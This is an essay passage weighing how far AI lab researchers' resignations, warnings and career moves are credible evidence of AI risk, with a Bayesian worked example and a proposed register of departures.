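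Some of what Coxon has said since September weakens his story. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would do later. That is much milder than "Neither company is acting responsibly", which he wrote when he resigned. At Stanford he said he was not sure that leaving had been right and that he might go back to an AI company. A campaigner who cared only about effect would have kept quiet about these things, so a novice has more reason to believe Coxon's account of what he saw. If he did go back, though, part of his sacrifice would have been temporary.

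Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon considered moving to a safety role at Anthropic, concluded that even this would feel like complicity in the race, and met Kokotajlo, who told him that quitting was the right decision. Because Coxon did not decide alone, a novice who counts the two men's resignations as separate pieces of evidence will overrate them a little.

### Speaking up and staying

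Evan Hubinger backed Coxon the next day and kept his job. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". An American court deciding whether to admit hearsay would consider these remarks separately, because the first flatters his employer and only the second could damage it. With a stock market listing weeks away, the second remark might have lost him the goodwill of colleagues and, if he holds shares, money. But he leads the alignment work that he says is unfinished, so his admission also helps make the case for giving his own team more support.

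In November 2025 Robert O'Callahan, a programmer at Google DeepMind, wrote in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (O'Callahan 2025) that AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity and that he thought about resigning almost every day. He stayed because his own work was far removed from making AI more capable. He resigned in the autumn of 2026, explaining in a statement, which thezvi reprints, that his team was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper.

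He doesn't say in his statement what he gave up by leaving. But the older post is useful evidence because it shows that he held this opinion while Google was paying him, and long before quitting in alarm made front-page news. It also reveals a different kind of stake, since O'Callahan is a Christian who expects God to weigh his responsibility for speeding up AI. Resigning could therefore ease his conscience even if it slowed nothing down.

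Before writing that post, O'Callahan spent three weeks visiting DeepMind offices and asking colleagues about the danger. He met nobody who was strongly confident of avoiding disaster, but many thought that if they didn't build the technology, someone else would. He also asked whether Google would let its chatbot produce erotic conversation. Some colleagues said they would quit if it did, and O'Callahan noticed that they were firmer about this than about the threat to human existence. People resign over what they would be ashamed to take part in, which may not be what they think is most likely to kill people, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of how large insiders think the risk is.

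Joe Carlsmith moved in the other direction, from a funder of safety research to an AI company. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly investigating how dangerous AI could become, and left in November 2025 for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and added that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He also disclosed that Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but that he can write freely about everything else.

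He sacrificed nothing by moving, and probably gained a great deal. He accepted shares, at least for the time being, and said his reasons included donations, helping his family and his own freedom. One reader objected that a person whose work could bear on whether Anthropic's systems are safe should not stand to lose a fortune if they turn out to be unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that he had hardly ever thought about his own shares when arguing inside the company for costly measures. Somebody else pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them, which was true of the forensic experts Murrie studied.

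Another commenter suggested that a shareholder's warning might be more credible because it goes against the shareholder's interest. He thought this worked only inside Anthropic, where colleagues hold the same shares and know what would hurt the price. Outsiders can't easily tell what is good for the company, and many assume that talk of extinction helps it, so they may take the same warning as advertising when they see it on X.

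Carlsmith was alarmed about AI before he joined Anthropic, so his job there can't have caused his alarm. In a 2021 report he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent by 2070, and the next year he raised it to more than 10 percent. If he lowers his estimate now that he works at Anthropic, the change will be much harder to interpret. He promises to keep in touch with people who disagree with his colleagues, but he declines to promise that he won't come to agree with his colleagues, since they might be right.

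Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a similar move in two steps. *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* announced the first, and he later joined Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, whose brother Dario then worked at OpenAI. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky has also said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop development once a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade others to stop or only make them laugh. Stating such a condition requires no sacrifice, but the public can later hold him to it.

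### Costs on the other side

People who become less worried can also suffer for it. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, in 2022 and left three years later to start Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Fortune reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a traitor. He lost standing with people like her but gained a company, and by the time Barnett and colleagues published their case against the doom arguments, the company depended on that case being right.

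Jaime Sevilla, another of Epoch's founders, is a better test because he stayed there. He has written that he started the organisation partly to get more evidence about the risk and became more sceptical of the risk as he learned more. Donors who fear AI had supported Epoch, and some members of the effective altruism movement said afterwards that they felt misled about its purpose, so he could expect his candour to lose him support. But OpenAI also paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, so he did not depend on worried donors alone.

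Nobody seems to have documented a case of a safety researcher losing a grant for concluding that the risk was low. That may mean it seldom happens, or only that funders don't publish their reasons for not renewing grants. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who criticised the methods of existential risk research without denying the risk, said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over their paper. Some scholars they consulted had feared for their funding. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism thought those fears were unwarranted.

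Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and a critic of the technology, had doubted for decades that programs of this kind could come near human thought. In 2023 he said that AI's progress frightened him and that it was traumatic to watch some of his core beliefs collapse. Changing one's mind is easier with no reputation at stake. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter who had considered AI a "nothingburger" now thinks the safety community was right about how fast AI would progress, but leaves open whether the community is right about the danger.

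Yann LeCun kept telling the public that language models would never reach human-level intelligence while his employer, Meta, spent billions building them. This reassured people who feared such systems, but it went against Meta's interest. He has since left and founded a company based on the same opinion, so expressing it now serves his own interest. Scott Jenson, whom the blogger Willison quotes, wrote a month after leaving Google that the AI projects he had worked on were "poorly motivated" and driven by panic about falling behind.

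Sam Altman's alarm seemed to cost OpenAI a great deal. Globes' Hebrew-language article *How a 27-Year-Old Researcher's Tweet Managed to Delay a Trillion-Dollar IPO* (2026) reports that he gave growing worries about AI safety as the main reason for not listing OpenAI in 2026, and estimates that the sale would have raised at least $60 billion. But the article also says the company may already have planned the delay. Investors later offered OpenAI less than it had hoped for, so a listing might have disappointed anyway. Because OpenAI may have given up little by waiting, the delay is weak evidence that Altman's worries were sincere.

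### Sincerity and accuracy

A sacrifice makes a warning more credible by ruling out other explanations for it. Suppose a novice who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real hears a warning from a company researcher. She thinks there is an even chance that he is acting as a publicist and would warn whatever he believed. Otherwise he is sincere, and sincere researchers warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. The warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and raises her estimate to 24 percent. Then he resigns and forfeits a fortune, which convinces her that he is sincere. The likelihood ratio of his warning becomes 0.8/0.4, or 2, and her estimate rises to 33 percent.

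She should stop at 33 percent, however much he gives up, because sincere researchers also raise false alarms. To go higher, she would need to know something about his judgement, such as how his earlier predictions turned out or whether he had seen results that others hadn't. The same reasoning applies to Sevilla and Hofstadter.

Leaving can also benefit the person who leaves. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a complaint about its safety culture, joined Anthropic within weeks. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI the same month and founded Safe Superintelligence. Jacopo Pantaleoni gave up a substantial amount of unvested stock when he left the chip maker Nvidia, according to The Information, and soon published a book arguing that the real danger of AI is the concentration of power in a few technology giants. Coxon testified before the New York City Council less than a month after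 resigning.

Rewards of this kind cast doubt on a person's motive only if the person could have foreseen them. Lichtenberg reports that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and that the one Mrinank Sharma wrote on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon's passed 100 million. He had arranged a newspaper interview, so he hoped for attention, but he could not have expected this much given how the earlier posts had done. The extra views also don't make him more credible than Sharma. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had prepared the audience, and cites research on how repetition alone can make even a false claim seem plausible.

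### The exits nobody hears about

News coverage favours departures with a dramatic message, so the public hears from an unusually worried group. A researcher who leaves because she finds the work dull, or because she thinks AI is overrated, rarely makes the front page, and one who weighs the danger and stays has nothing to announce. thezvi notes that those who do speak about the danger are more often former employees than current ones. O'Callahan had heard that some of DeepMind's strongest critics had already left.

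Suppose that the leading companies employ 10,000 people, and that each year one in 2,000 would quit with a public warning even if the danger were imaginary. There would then be five such exits in an average year, and almost certainly at least one. Suppose also that there would be ten on average if the danger were real. A novice who hears only that somebody has quit in alarm should then hardly change her mind. A full count would help her much more, because ten exits would multiply her odds that the danger is real by about 7, and five would cut them to about a fifth. This assumes that people decide separately. Coxon's meeting with Kokotajlo suggests that they don't always, and Mowshowitz describes the recent run of warnings as a cascade.

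Nobody keeps such a count. A useful register would list everyone who left a leading AI company, quietly or not, along with the number who stayed. For each person, it would record when they joined and left, what kind of work they did, and whether they had access to unreleased systems. It would also record which shares they kept or forfeited and whether they had signed anything that limited what they could say. It should include their opinion of the risk when they joined, their reason for leaving in their own words, and what they did next. Someone would have to update the entries, since Coxon gave two different answers about his OpenAI shares within a few days and may return to the industry.

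The register should also cover safety nonprofits and their funders, or it would miss the researchers who became less worried. Few people would want their employer or the public to read their entry, so an independent body would probably have to collect the answers in confidence and publish only totals. Even then, people with a grievance might be the most eager to reply. American law requires a listed company such as Anthropic to announce when its directors and most senior officers leave, but not when a researcher does.
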